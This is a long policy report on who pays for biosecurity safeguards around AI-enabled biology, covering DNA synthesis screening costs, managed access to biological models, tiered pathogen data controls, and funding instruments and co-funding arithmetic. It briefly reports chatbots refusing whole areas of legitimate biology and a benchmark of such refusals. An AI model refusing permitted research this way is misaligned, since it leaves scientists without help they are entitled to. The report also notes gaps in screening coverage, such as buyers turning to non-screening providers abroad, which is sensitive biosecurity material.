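# Funding biosecurity for AI-enabled biology: who pays, through which instruments, and why

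## AI biology, the infrastructure that secures it and who funds it

AI biology is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) models to analyse, predict or design biological molecules, organisms and experiments. Researchers already use it to design vaccines and enzymes and to predict how viruses will mutate. Some of these abilities could also help a malicious person build a dangerous pathogen, or make an accident in a legitimate laboratory worse. Security infrastructure means the shared tools, services, data controls, standards and staff that make such misuse or accidents less likely or less harmful.

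Checking who is ordering DNA, keeping screening software current and maintaining a vaccine production line that sits idle between outbreaks all cost money. Governments, charities and companies each pay part of the bill. Who should pay the rest is disputed, partly because whoever buys a safeguard usually gets only a small share of the protection it provides.

### What the models contribute

Biologists use two main kinds of AI model. General-purpose chatbots, which run on large language models, learn mostly from text. They pull together findings from the literature, suggest experimental plans, write analysis code and help troubleshoot failed experiments. Biological AI models learn from DNA, protein sequences, molecular structures and laboratory measurements, and produce predictions or designs. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *Artificial intelligence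 and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews later results from generative models. ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models of DNA, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory.

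In early 2020, vaccine designers waited about six weeks after the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence for a solved structure of its spike protein. Current AI models could predict the structure of a similar viral protein in hours, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

The two families are becoming harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Agents, AI systems that carry out multistep tasks and call other software along the way, also connect the two families. Using an agent called CRISPR-GPT, junior researchers planned and completed gene-editing experiments. A safeguard that covers only specialised biological models,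 or only chatbots, will therefore miss part of what it is meant to cover.

### From a design to physical material

To test a design made on a computer, a researcher usually sends the sequence to a provider, a company that makes DNA or RNA to order. When the DNA arrives, the researcher puts it into cells or uses it to make a protein, measures what happens, and often feeds the result back into the AI model for another round. Some laboratories have benchtop machines that make DNA on site, and some have robots that run parts of the cycle. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes this arrangement as a stack of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Each layer is useful alone, and the risk comes from combining them. The National Academies call DNA synthesis the "critical chokepoint" between a digital design and its physical form.

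How much AI helps seems to depend on which part of this path a person is working on. Biosecurity researchers measure the help as "uplift", which the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system, compared with their ability without it. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, however, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues, who report both results, conclude that uplift is real but mostly digital, and that hands-on skill is still a substantial barrier. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory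 then validated. The Commission is more alarmed, citing trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a frontier model. Producing a working pathogen takes much more than a written plan, but the laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and the newest ones may help more with laboratory work.

### The safeguards along the path

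Model evaluation comes earliest. Testers measure, ideally before release, whether a model gives real help with dangerous work. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by the biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, covers an OpenAI model released to selected organisations in June 2026. The company's biological content filters were switched off so that testers could see what the model itself could do. Such work needs secure computing, expert staff and agreed benchmarks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that, as of July 2026, no US federal framework required developers to evaluate a model this way before releasing it.

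Managed access means giving a model or dataset only to users who have passed a check, under set terms. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four risk levels. Anyone may use tools at the lowest level. Users must provide an email address or phone number and a plausible affiliation at the second level, verify their identity and membership of the scientific community at the third, and document a specific project at the fourth. Developers also choose how to provide access, either through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send queries while the model stays on the developer's computers, or by releasing the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. In one detailed assessment that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the biological tools classed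 as potentially dangerous were already fully open source, so managed access is most useful for tools that developers have not yet released.

The checks hinder some honest users. Mpox vaccine researchers lost several weeks because the AlphaFold 3 API initially barred them, one of them told the National Academies. Chatbots that refuse to discuss whole areas of biology create a similar problem. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for such refusals, recommends opening some restricted content to verified scientists with institutional oversight, but systems for verifying them are not yet used systematically in AI biosecurity.

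*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of biological data would sit at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 would hold data on viral variants more dangerous than the known natural strains. Qualified scientists could work on the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model inside such an environment would take far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to invest in it. They call the levels hypotheses because researchers don't yet know which types of data make a model more dangerous.

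In synthesis screening, a provider checks what DNA or RNA is being ordered, and by whom, before making and shipping it. Most large providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, and follow its voluntary standard. They compare each order with lists of worrying sequences and verify that the customer is legitimate. Screening can miss dangerous orders, and it needs constant upkeep as design tools improve.

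Laboratory security covers the people, stocks and equipment inside the building, including who may enter, who may handle a pathogen and who signs off an experiment. It is the main protection against insiders, who have already passed the earlier checks. In automated laboratories, it also includes a log of what the machines did and human approval before each safety-critical step.

The remaining safeguards apply once a pathogen is spreading, and they work whether it came from nature, an accident or an attack. Outbreak detection combines clinical reports with samples from wastewater or air. One method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories do not need to know in advance what they are looking for. Investigators then use microbial forensics to try to establish where the organism came from. Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic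 tests used against a biological threat. They benefit from early spending. For example, years of laboratory work on the MERS coronavirus had already shown which changes stabilise its spike protein, and vaccine makers used the same changes in COVID-19 vaccines when that disease appeared.

### Dual use and dual benefit

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both helpful and harmful ends. For example, a model that predicts how readily a new virus will spread can guide a vaccine team, but it could also guide someone trying to make the virus worse. Calling an investment dual-benefit means claiming that it improves security and also advances research or health. People use the term for three quite different kinds of purchase.

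Funders sometimes pay for security tools that also speed research. The platforms that Carter and Butchello want funders to build would control access to risky models, keep those models up to date, give them a simple interface and let scientists compare similar ones side by side. Most of the scientific value comes from the last three features, which an identity check alone would not provide. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise suggest that sorting pathogen data into levels could push laboratories towards common formats, which would help legitimate model builders. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

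In other cases, the funder is paying for a research tool and has security designed into it from the start. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, is planning an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine to speed up work on vaccines against unknown diseases. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe tiered access, data security and an automated agent that could monitor for misuse. The research would go ahead without these safeguards, so the security funding is only their added cost. Both writers work with CEPI and say that technical development has only just begun, so the platform is evidence of intent more than of results.

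The third purchase is a defence that also helps treat or prevent ordinary disease. Sequencing-based diagnostics can detect an engineered pathogen or identify the cause of a puzzling infection in a hospital patient, and vaccine factories can make routine products between emergencies. Such spending has benefits even if no attack ever comes. It is hard to decide how much of it to count as security spending, since a health service might have bought the same equipment anyway.

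### Who funds it

Research agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the United States, mainly fund new knowledge. They choose projects through expert review and pay for a fixed term. That works well for inventing a better screening method but poorly for upkeep. A managed access platform, for example, needs computing, software maintenance and people to verify users for as long as it runs. Carter and Butchello found that academic developers often lack the money and staff for this. *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, urges NSF and NIH to support the platforms directly. Agencies can influence security more cheaply through what they choose to fund. NTI's *Risky Business* offers funders a quick risk screen for every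 proposal and a detailed review for the few that need it. The Bio Funders Compact, described in NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*, is a shared commitment to build biosafety and biosecurity into funding decisions.

Defence and health agencies have a duty to protect soldiers or the public, and many can buy finished products as well as research. The US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, for instance, pays companies to bring countermeasures through late-stage development. These agencies favour things they expect to use, such as detection systems, vaccines and stockpiles. In Britain, public health, animal health and defence science agencies will work with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as backed by public money and company commitments. A tool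 that every agency needs a little can easily be left out of all their budgets. NTI (2025) makes a related complaint that US biosecurity policy is scattered across federal agencies with gaps in between, and it wants Congress to create a single agency for the job.

Philanthropies have the most freedom because they can pay for a policy paper, a prototype or an engineer's salary without a law that authorises it. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* programme has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, for work ranging from affordable respirators and germ-killing far-UVC light to the governance of DNA synthesis. Sentinel Bio, another philanthropy, collaborates with CEPI on its platform and also paid for Carter and Butchello's framework. Philanthropies therefore fund both the safeguards and some of the arguments for spending more on security.

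AI companies pay for testing and safeguards on their own models, and increasingly make in-kind contributions of computing credits, model access or staff time. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model, for defensive projects such as outbreak modelling and countermeasure development. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes that the company would supply models, evaluations and support, which it already produces, while governments would fund validation, testing infrastructure and manufacturing capacity. Model credits are of little use to a team that cannot also afford a laboratory and technicians.

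Private investors need a return, so they back products with paying customers, such as diagnostics, drug-design software and laboratory automation. Companies such as Tamarind Bio and Benchling host biological tools for commercial users, and Carter and Butchello think the access controls on such platforms may also meet some biosecurity needs, although nobody built them for that purpose. A hazard database that every provider can use for free is much harder to sell.

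### The instruments

Governments and funders have several ways to get a safeguard built, and they differ in who has to find the money first.

| Instrument | How it works | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for a stated project, usually whether or not the project succeeds | The funder |
| In-kind contribution | Computing credits, model access or staff time instead of cash | The giver |
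| Grant condition | A requirement that a recipient must meet to receive or keep research money | The recipient, unless the grant covers the cost |
| Mandate | A legal duty that applies whether or not an actor receives public money | The regulated actor, which may pass the cost to customers |
| Prize | A set reward for whoever reaches a stated result | The competitors |
| Purchase guarantee | A promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, if someone develops it | The developer, until the purchase |
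| Tax credit | A cut in tax for those who spend on an approved purpose | The spender, with part of the cost returned by the treasury |
| Liability | A rule that makes an actor pay for harm it has caused | The actor at fault, or its insurer |

More than one of these instruments can produce the same safeguard. In April 2024 the US government issued a framework under which agencies that fund life sciences were to require their grantees to buy DNA only from providers that screen orders. This grant condition reached private companies through their customers. The Belfer Center proposes a mandate for the same check, which would also cover orders that involve no federal money.

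## Why security costs and benefits fall on different actors

People who disagree about how to fund biosecurity mostly agree that it is short of money because whoever pays for a safeguard gets little of the protection. When a company checks a DNA order and refuses it as dangerous, the company pays for the check, but the people protected are mostly strangers who will never hear of it. Economists call this protection of others an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it.

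Protection against pandemics is also a public good. Everyone can benefit from it whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. As a result, markets supply too little of it. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes this problem among DNA providers. Each company bears its own screening costs but cannot capture the full social benefit, so the industry invests too little in screening.

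Biosecurity is short of both staff and investment. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the US think tank IFP, calls DNA synthesis security an "orphan issue" and counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on it full-time. Drug companies and startups fund most AI drug design. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, point out that these companies concentrate on common diseases with a clear market, which leaves little work on the rare or engineered pathogens that matter most for biodefence.

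### A provider that screens while rivals do not

Most of the cost of screening is for staff. A trained reviewer has to look at every order the software flags, contact the customer and decide whether to ship. Providers told RAND's interviewers that they spend more on training, labour and customer checks than on the screening tool. RAND's cost-benefit model uses a cost of €100 per flagged order, though some companies now cite about $20.

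Sources differ on how burdensome the cost of screening is. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* calls it "modest". For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 providers and related organisations in autumn 2023. Three providers that screened against their own databases did not find screening too expensive, while the other established members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said the cost was noticeable. For a few of them, the largest burden was delay, because human review holds up orders. Seven of the organisations passed at least some of the expense on to customers.

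The burden of screening has probably grown. DNA keeps getting cheaper to make but reviewers' time does not, so screening takes a rising share of total cost. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* described this problem in 2017 and attributed most of the cost of sequence screening to ambiguous orders, which need a highly trained person's judgement. Automation has helped since then, but *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from 2024, still lists falling prices and rising order volumes among the barriers to wider screening.

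The provider pays for security checks and its customers face higher prices or delays, but the public benefits. Rival companies can skip the checks, charge less and ship sooner, while free-riding on the good reputation that careful companies have earned for the industry.

### When screening pays: an invented example

In a hypothetical example, a provider fills 100 orders at a margin of €10 each and makes €1,000 without screening. If three of those orders need a €100 check, screening costs an average of €3 an order and reduces the provider's profit to €700. If no buyer cares about screening, the provider gives up €300 and gains nothing in return.

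Now suppose that a share *g* of buyers may use only providers that screen every order, perhaps because a funder or a university insists on it. A provider that does not screen loses all of these restricted buyers, and its profit falls to €1,000 × (1 − *g*). A provider that screens keeps everyone and makes €700. Screening is the better choice when

700 > 1,000 × (1 − *g*), that is, when *g* > 30%.

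The threshold is the cost of screening divided by the margin. If a free tool cut the cost to €1 an order, the screening provider would make €900 and the threshold would drop to 10%.

This result no longer holds if the buyers' rule requires screening only for the restricted buyers' own orders. The provider can then screen those orders, sell to everyone else at the full margin and make €1,000 − €300 × *g*. That is more than €700 for any *g* below 100%, so it will never screen the rest.

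| Provider's choice | Profit at *g* = 10% | Profit at *g* = 30% | Profit at *g* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen nothing | €900 | €700 | €500 |
| Screen every order at €3 | €700 | €700 | €700 |
| Screen every order at €1 | €900 | €900 | €900 |
| Screen only restricted buyers' orders at €3, if their rule allows it | €970 | €910 | €850 |

The outcome in the last row also provides the least security for its cost. Most buyers who accept such a rule are established laboratories overseen by a funder or employer. A malicious buyer would be among the customers whose orders nobody checks.

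The example assumes a fixed price and customers who stay unless a rule forces them to leave, but neither assumption holds in practice. If the provider could add €1 to its price without losing anyone, it would make €800 by screening, and the threshold would fall from 30% to 20%. Screening could also drive customers away or attract them. Twist Bioscience, a large US provider, tells investors that it generally has no long-term contracts and that customers have no obligation to reorder. If a fifth of the unrestricted buyers left because screening slowed their orders, the threshold would rise to about 39%. If screening instead brought in ten orders from restricted buyers who had been using a rival, profit would be €770 and the threshold would fall to 23%.

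If enough buyers switch providers, the market could split in two, with restricted buyers using the providers that screen and everyone else using those that do not. Each provider would then face a *g* close to 100% or close to zero. Raising the average *g* across the market would mostly enlarge the group of providers that screen, without getting the others to start screening.

Small providers have a harder time than in the example, because part of the cost is fixed. A company needs a working system and someone trained to run it whether it fills 100 orders or 1,000. If the whole €300 were fixed, a provider with 1,000 orders would pay 30 cents per order, and its threshold would be only 3%.

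The Common Mechanism, open-source screening software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), is a real example of such a free tool. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it among available tools. Providers say that most of their spending comes after the software has flagged something, so free software alone is unlikely to cut costs by two-thirds. To do that, it would also have to raise fewer false alarms or come with help in checking customers.

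### What providers say and how many of them screen

The companies that spoke to RAND said they cannot currently compete with businesses that do not screen, or that screen but make poor use of the results. Most favoured a legal duty to screen for that reason. They also expected the duty to burden smaller companies at first, especially those with few orders or thin margins, and thought some would need support. They praised the free screening tools, which philanthropy funds.

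The DNA providers interviewed disagreed about whether screening would lose them customers. Some feared that buyers put off by it would turn to illegal suppliers or make their own DNA with a benchtop machine. Others had seen no harm to their business, and those with a large, changing customer base said they would not notice a small loss. Most thought that explaining the checks to customers would help, but a few expected buyers with tight deadlines to switch providers anyway. Unclear reporting arrangements also discouraged providers. Interviewees knew whom to contact about a worrying order in Britain and the United States but not in the EU, and they did not know what authorities did with reports.

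RAND did not select these interviewees to be representative. Companies willing to talk about biosecurity are more likely to screen already, and a company that already screens would gain if the law made its rivals pay for screening too. Kane and Parker's sample is skewed the same way. Of the 56 organisations they approached, 18 took part, including 14 members of the consortium and the consortium itself. The interviews are good evidence of how careful companies see their competitors, but they contain much less about the competitors themselves.

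Nobody else knows much about those competitors either. RAND reports that IBBIS's global map of DNA synthesis companies lists about 1,000 companies in 81 countries. IBBIS knows that 69 of them screen and 16 do not, but it has no information on most of the remaining 915 or so. Longterm Wiki reproduces a description of the map that gives a lower total of more than 700 companies, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines. The count probably depends on its date or on what qualifies as a provider. On either total, most companies' screening practices are unknown.

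Screening covers more of the market than a count of companies suggests, because the largest companies do screen. According to one market analysis cited by RAND, five companies (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist Bioscience, IDT and Eurofins) earn roughly 45–50% of global gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the consortium. Policy papers often put consortium members' market share higher, at about 80%, a figure that dates from the consortium's launch in 2009. In the launch announcement, which Bionity carried as *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five founding companies said they represented approximately 80% of global gene synthesis capacity. GEN, a trade magazine, repeated the figure and put the number of gene synthesis companies worldwide at 40 to 50.

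The industry has changed a great deal since then, and RAND notes that the claim remains unverified. The claim was also originally about capacity, which differs from revenue or number of orders. If the market analysis is right, members have at least about half of the market by revenue, but their exact share is unknown. Even if the 80% figure were true, it would be only partly reassuring, because a malicious buyer needs just one willing seller, which could as easily be a small company as a large one.

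### Reputation and liability

Some providers screen even though no law requires it, and one reason is reputation. A company whose product was used in an attack might not survive the publicity. Twist Bioscience's *Guiding Principles and Business Ethics* presents biosecurity as part of the company's responsibility as a supplier and describes its work with governments and other providers on shared practices. Many of the providers who told Kane and Parker that screening had a cost also called it reasonable compared with the cost of producing a dangerous sequence.

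Screening improves a provider's reputation only if customers can tell that it is done well, which is hard to judge from outside. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that there is no agreed way to verify that a provider screens effectively. A company that claims to screen but does it badly can get the same credit as a careful rival. Beal and Alexanian propose certification, like the marks on electrical goods and green buildings, so that providers could advertise good practice. They lead the consortium writing one of the standards such a scheme would use, so they have a stake in the idea, but their diagnosis of the problem does not depend on it. Certification would do most for companies that sell to cautious customers, because a provider that competes on speed and price might never apply.

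The other private reason is liability, the risk of having to pay for harm or for breaking a rule. In most countries, export control law is the main way to punish a provider. Beal and Alexanian explain that penalties follow only when regulators find that a company has shipped dangerous material to a foreign buyer without the right licence. Companies therefore have much less reason to check domestic orders than foreign ones.

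The rules are also vague about which orders a provider should accept. Government lists name organisms and toxins, but customers order stretches of DNA, which may be harmless even if they come from a listed organism. When an industry working group sorted a set of test sequences, its members agreed on whether 76.4% were benign or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1%, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. Providers lose legitimate customers if they refuse doubtful orders, and may be fined for accepting them if officials later take a stricter view. Beal and Alexanian conclude that even providers that screen well have a reason to oppose tough enforcement until they have a clear standard.

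The threat of a lawsuit gives a company far too weak a reason to prevent the worst events, because it cannot pay out more than it has. A hypothetical provider with assets of €50 million could cover only 1% of the loss from an outbreak that does €5 billion of damage, even if investigators traced the outbreak to its product and a court held it fully responsible. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer could charge careless providers more, but the insurer would need the same proof of good screening that customers lack.

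### An academic group with no budget for safeguards

University researchers often gain more professional credit for releasing their tools openly than for restricting access to them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees, explains that these committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software. They now reward code and model weights that anyone can download. Most would not see a managed-access release as a comparable contribution, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host the model. This is one committee member's account.

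Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and universities produced the vast majority of those whose origin is known. Only 3.2% of all the models have any documented safeguard. The share is 95% among the frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest. Large AI companies have revenue, security staff and a brand to protect, while a university group may have a grant that ends next year.

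The 3.2% figure exaggerates the gap, since many biological models need no special protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential. That is still much larger than the 3.2% of models with safeguards, although the two studies looked at different sets of tools. Epoch AI also did not test whether the safeguards it recorded work.

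The cost of managed access is easy to underestimate at the start of a project. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about fees for cloud hosting and for lawyers to handle licence agreements, on top of staff costs. Even a simple registration system can lapse in a group with high staff turnover. US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed, but some foreign scientists may not want to register with a US government body.

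The group that builds a model pays for its safeguards and legitimate users give up some time, but the benefit goes to the public. Other groups can free-ride by releasing their own models openly and gaining the users and citations that the restricted model loses. This does more damage than ordinary free-riding because once another group publishes an equally capable model, the first group's spending protects hardly anyone. By contrast, if someone refuses to contribute to a vaccine stockpile, the doses that others bought still work.

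### A data host whose controls protect other people

A database of pathogen measurements is useful to a few thousand specialists at most, but its access controls could protect anyone. Most of the people protected will never know the database exists. The host pays for secure storage, identity checks and staff to review requests, and researchers have to wait for access. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the NIH's controls on human genetic data as a warning, because committees there can take months to consider a request and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

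AI developers would also benefit from controls they did not pay for. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if hosts keep the most sensitive data secure, there is less reason to worry about openly released models, and simpler built-in safeguards could be enough for some models. A host's spending could therefore save money for the academic groups that cannot afford their own safeguards, but no market exists in which the host could charge them for it.

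Hosts that keep their databases open can free-ride, much as developers who release their models openly can. They avoid the expense of controls, and their databases are more convenient for depositors and users. Bloomfield and colleagues want the controls to apply only to new data, so a host that adopted them early would bear the cost immediately, while the protection would build up slowly as new data replaced old.

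One proposal is for Congress to pay public or private bodies to build a shared platform for secure research, with usage fees that could help cover its running costs. Public money suits construction because the public gets most of the benefit. The fees are harder to justify because they would fall on scientists who follow the rules, and a small laboratory that could not afford them might make do with older, open data or drop the project.

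Some hosts have a better reason to pay for security than others. CEPI exists to prevent epidemics, so protecting people who will never use its planned AI platform is already part of its job. It can count that protection as a result, while a university library would treat it only as an expense. According to Carter and Olsen, the platform's expected users include public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, so CEPI would also hear quickly if the controls hindered work on a vaccine. During an outbreak, delay harms the public as well as the researcher, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant ongoing outbreak.

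### A country whose rules push orders abroad

Governments face the same problem as providers, on a larger scale. A country that requires screening pays for inspectors, and its companies and laboratories pay to comply. Outbreaks cross borders, so much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. A country with no such rules shares that protection and may win orders from customers who want their DNA faster or with fewer questions. Beal and Alexanian call this "provider shopping" and worry that one country's overly strict standards could discourage others from adopting any.

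Screening guidance from the British and American governments gave European residents some protection. RAND's interviewees said that this guidance influenced multinational providers that also sell in Europe. The EU had no binding rule or guidance of its own on screening before the European Commission proposed one in December 2025. The protection was patchy, because the guidance influenced only companies with a reason to care about the British and American markets.

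A country's benefit also depends on what other countries do. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the net benefit of mandatory screening to Britain would be six times as large if screening improved worldwide. The EU gains less from wider adoption in RAND's model, about 50%, perhaps because a bigger market already controls more of its supply.

It is unclear how many orders would move abroad. RAND expects the number to be limited, since DNA is a small part of most research budgets and the big providers already meet similar expectations in several countries. That is reasonable for honest laboratories, which have little to gain from changing suppliers to avoid a short check. But a buyer with something to hide has a much stronger reason to look abroad, so a country could lose almost no legitimate business while the few orders it most wanted to stop still went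 elsewhere. *Safety by design* reaches a similar conclusion on commercial grounds, arguing that a legal requirement would need broad international adoption for companies to compete on equal terms.

Data crosses borders even more easily than DNA, because a parcel of DNA has to clear customs while an open dataset can be copied to a server abroad within minutes. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore think their controls can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar ones.

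## The case for funding security as research infrastructure

The university groups and data hosts that cannot afford safeguards already depend on research funders for almost everything else. These funders pay for sequence databases, supercomputers and other shared equipment that no single laboratory would buy and no company could sell at a profit. One view is that they should fund security in the same way, treating a secure data service or a free screening tool as shared equipment and covering some or all of its cost from the research budget.

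### What a research funder needs to see

A research funder has to defend each award to scientists who wanted the money for something else. It looks for scientific merit, meaning that the award will lead to better research; value for money, meaning that the same sum would not achieve more elsewhere; and additionality, meaning that the work would not happen without the award. The award must also fit the funder's remit, the purpose for which a government or founder gave it money. A vaccine stockpile might be excellent value and still not qualify, because it produces no research and falls within another body's remit.

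The argument on merit is that shared services raise the output of everyone who uses them. The Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures, is an example. According to the National Academies, AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 200,000 structures from this collection, which was useful because it was standardised, curated and public. Laboratories had been depositing structures for decades before anyone could have predicted AlphaFold. A shared security service could also save researchers effort. A scientist who orders DNA from three companies today has to pass three separate checks, and IFP proposes a credential that the scientist could earn once and use with every provider and AI platform.

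The comparison with the Protein Data Bank is limited because the Data Bank helped research by being open to everyone. A security service denies some people access, so its scientific merit has to come from whatever else it offers researchers.

Research into the risks themselves passes this test more easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) lists as a policy option a sustained, publicly funded programme of benchmarks and real-world studies of how much AI helps with biological tasks. One expert at the roundtable that informed it pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and used models from 2022. Researchers in a standing programme could test new models as they appear, without applying for a separate grant each time.

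Additionality is harder to show for screening software than for a service that no company offers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists commercial products, such as Battelle's UltraSEQ, alongside free ones. The gap is in free tools and shared definitions of dangerous sequences, which are hard to sell. IBBIS, which hosts the free Common Mechanism, argues that commercial tools may concentrate on regulatory compliance and neglect more speculative risks. IBBIS has an interest in saying so, but its argument is fair, because a provider that buys software mainly to comply with the law has little reason to pay for more than the law requires. A funder also has to ask whether a philanthropy would have paid anyway.

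Supporters also say the cost is small compared with the research portfolio. NTI wants Congress to reserve at least 1–2% of federal biotechnology investment for innovation in biosecurity and biosafety. It applies that share to the $15 billion that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has recommended over five years, which gives $150–300 million, or $30–60 million a year. NTI also asks for at least $8 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop safety standards for AI biology. However, a small share of a budget can still be poor value, and NTI presents its percentage as a guideline and does not estimate how much harm the money would prevent.

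The argument that best fits a science funder's remit is that an attack could lead to restrictions on the whole field. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free screening system called SecureDNA, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) expect that a deliberately caused pandemic would almost certainly lead to a backlash and "draconian restrictions". That is plausible, but the risk of restrictions will rarely justify funding by itself, though it can strengthen a case based on direct benefits to research. For example, a hypothetical funder that spends £1 billion a year on biology might expect an incident to destroy a tenth of the value of that work for three years, a loss of £300m. If this loss were the only consideration, a service costing £5m a year would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of such an incident by about 1.7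 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one service.

### A service that neither budget would buy alone

Some services are worth their cost only when their research and security benefits are counted together. For example, a hypothetical secure data and model service costs £5m a year. It is worth £4m a year to research, through faster access and better data, and £3m a year to security. A research funder paying for it alone would lose £1m a year and a security agency would lose £2m, so each would be right to turn it down. If they funded it together, they would gain £2m a year between them, because the combined benefit is £7m.

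The security agency will pay at most £3m, so the research funder must pay at least £2m. The research funder will pay at most £4m, so both are better off if it pays between £2m and £4m.

| Research pays | Security pays | Research gains | Security gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2m | £3m | £2m | Nothing |
| £2.5m | £2.5m | £1.5m | £0.5m |
| £3m | £2m | £1m | £1m |
| £3.5m | £1.5m | £0.5m | £1.5m |
| £4m | £1m | Nothing | £2m |

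If the two funders split the cost equally, the research funder gains three times as much as the security funder. For both to gain the same amount, the research funder has to pay £3m. If each paid in proportion to its benefit, the research funder would pay about £2.86m and the security funder about £2.14m.

In the example, the security features are assumed not to reduce the service's value to research. If the checks were so slow that the service was worth only £1.5m to research, the total benefit would be £4.5m, and the funders should not build it, however they split the cost. An applicant who exaggerates the research benefit can therefore win funding for a service that is not worth building.

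### Why each funder may wait for the other

The service opens only if both funders pay, so neither can free-ride by contributing nothing. Each still wants the other to pay most of the bill, and may gain by holding out for better terms.

Suppose the service would be useful for the next five years. If the research funder agrees now to pay £3m a year, it gains £1m a year, or £5m in all. If it insists on paying only a little over £2m and the security agency gives in after a year, the funder gains almost £2m in each of the four remaining years, or nearly £8m. Even after a two-year wait, it would gain nearly £6m. The security agency can make the same calculation. If both hold out for two years, they lose £4m of joint benefit and are no closer to a deal.

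Neither funder knows how much the service is worth to the other, so each can understate its own benefit. If each claims a benefit of only £2.4m, the total appears to be £4.8m, and a worthwhile service seems to be worth less than it costs. Budget cycles make agreement harder, because the funder that commits first may have to set money aside for a project that never starts. If a philanthropy might pay for everything, both agencies have another reason to wait.

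With a co-funding agreement, neither funder need fear going first, because each commits to a fixed share and neither commitment takes effect without the other. The agreement should also settle who pays if costs rise. If the service came to cost £6m a year, it would still be worth buying, but the research funder would have to pay at least £3m, because the security agency gets £3m of benefit. A contract that capped the research funder's share at £2.5m would leave the agency paying £3.5m, more than the service is worth to it.

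A matched grant replaces the haggling with a standing offer. If the research funder promises £1.50 for every £1 from the security agency, the agency gets a £5m service for £2m and both gain £1m. Any rate between about 67p and £4 per pound would leave both better off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes pledges in which a philanthropic funder matches outside donations at a set rate, such as two to one, up to a limit. Sentinel Bio offered to match up to $175,000 of industry contributions to the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), a group that writes screening standards. IBBIS's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU* reports that the SBRC has claimed over 80% of the match. Companies were evidently willing to contribute, though nobody knows how much they would have paid without the offer.

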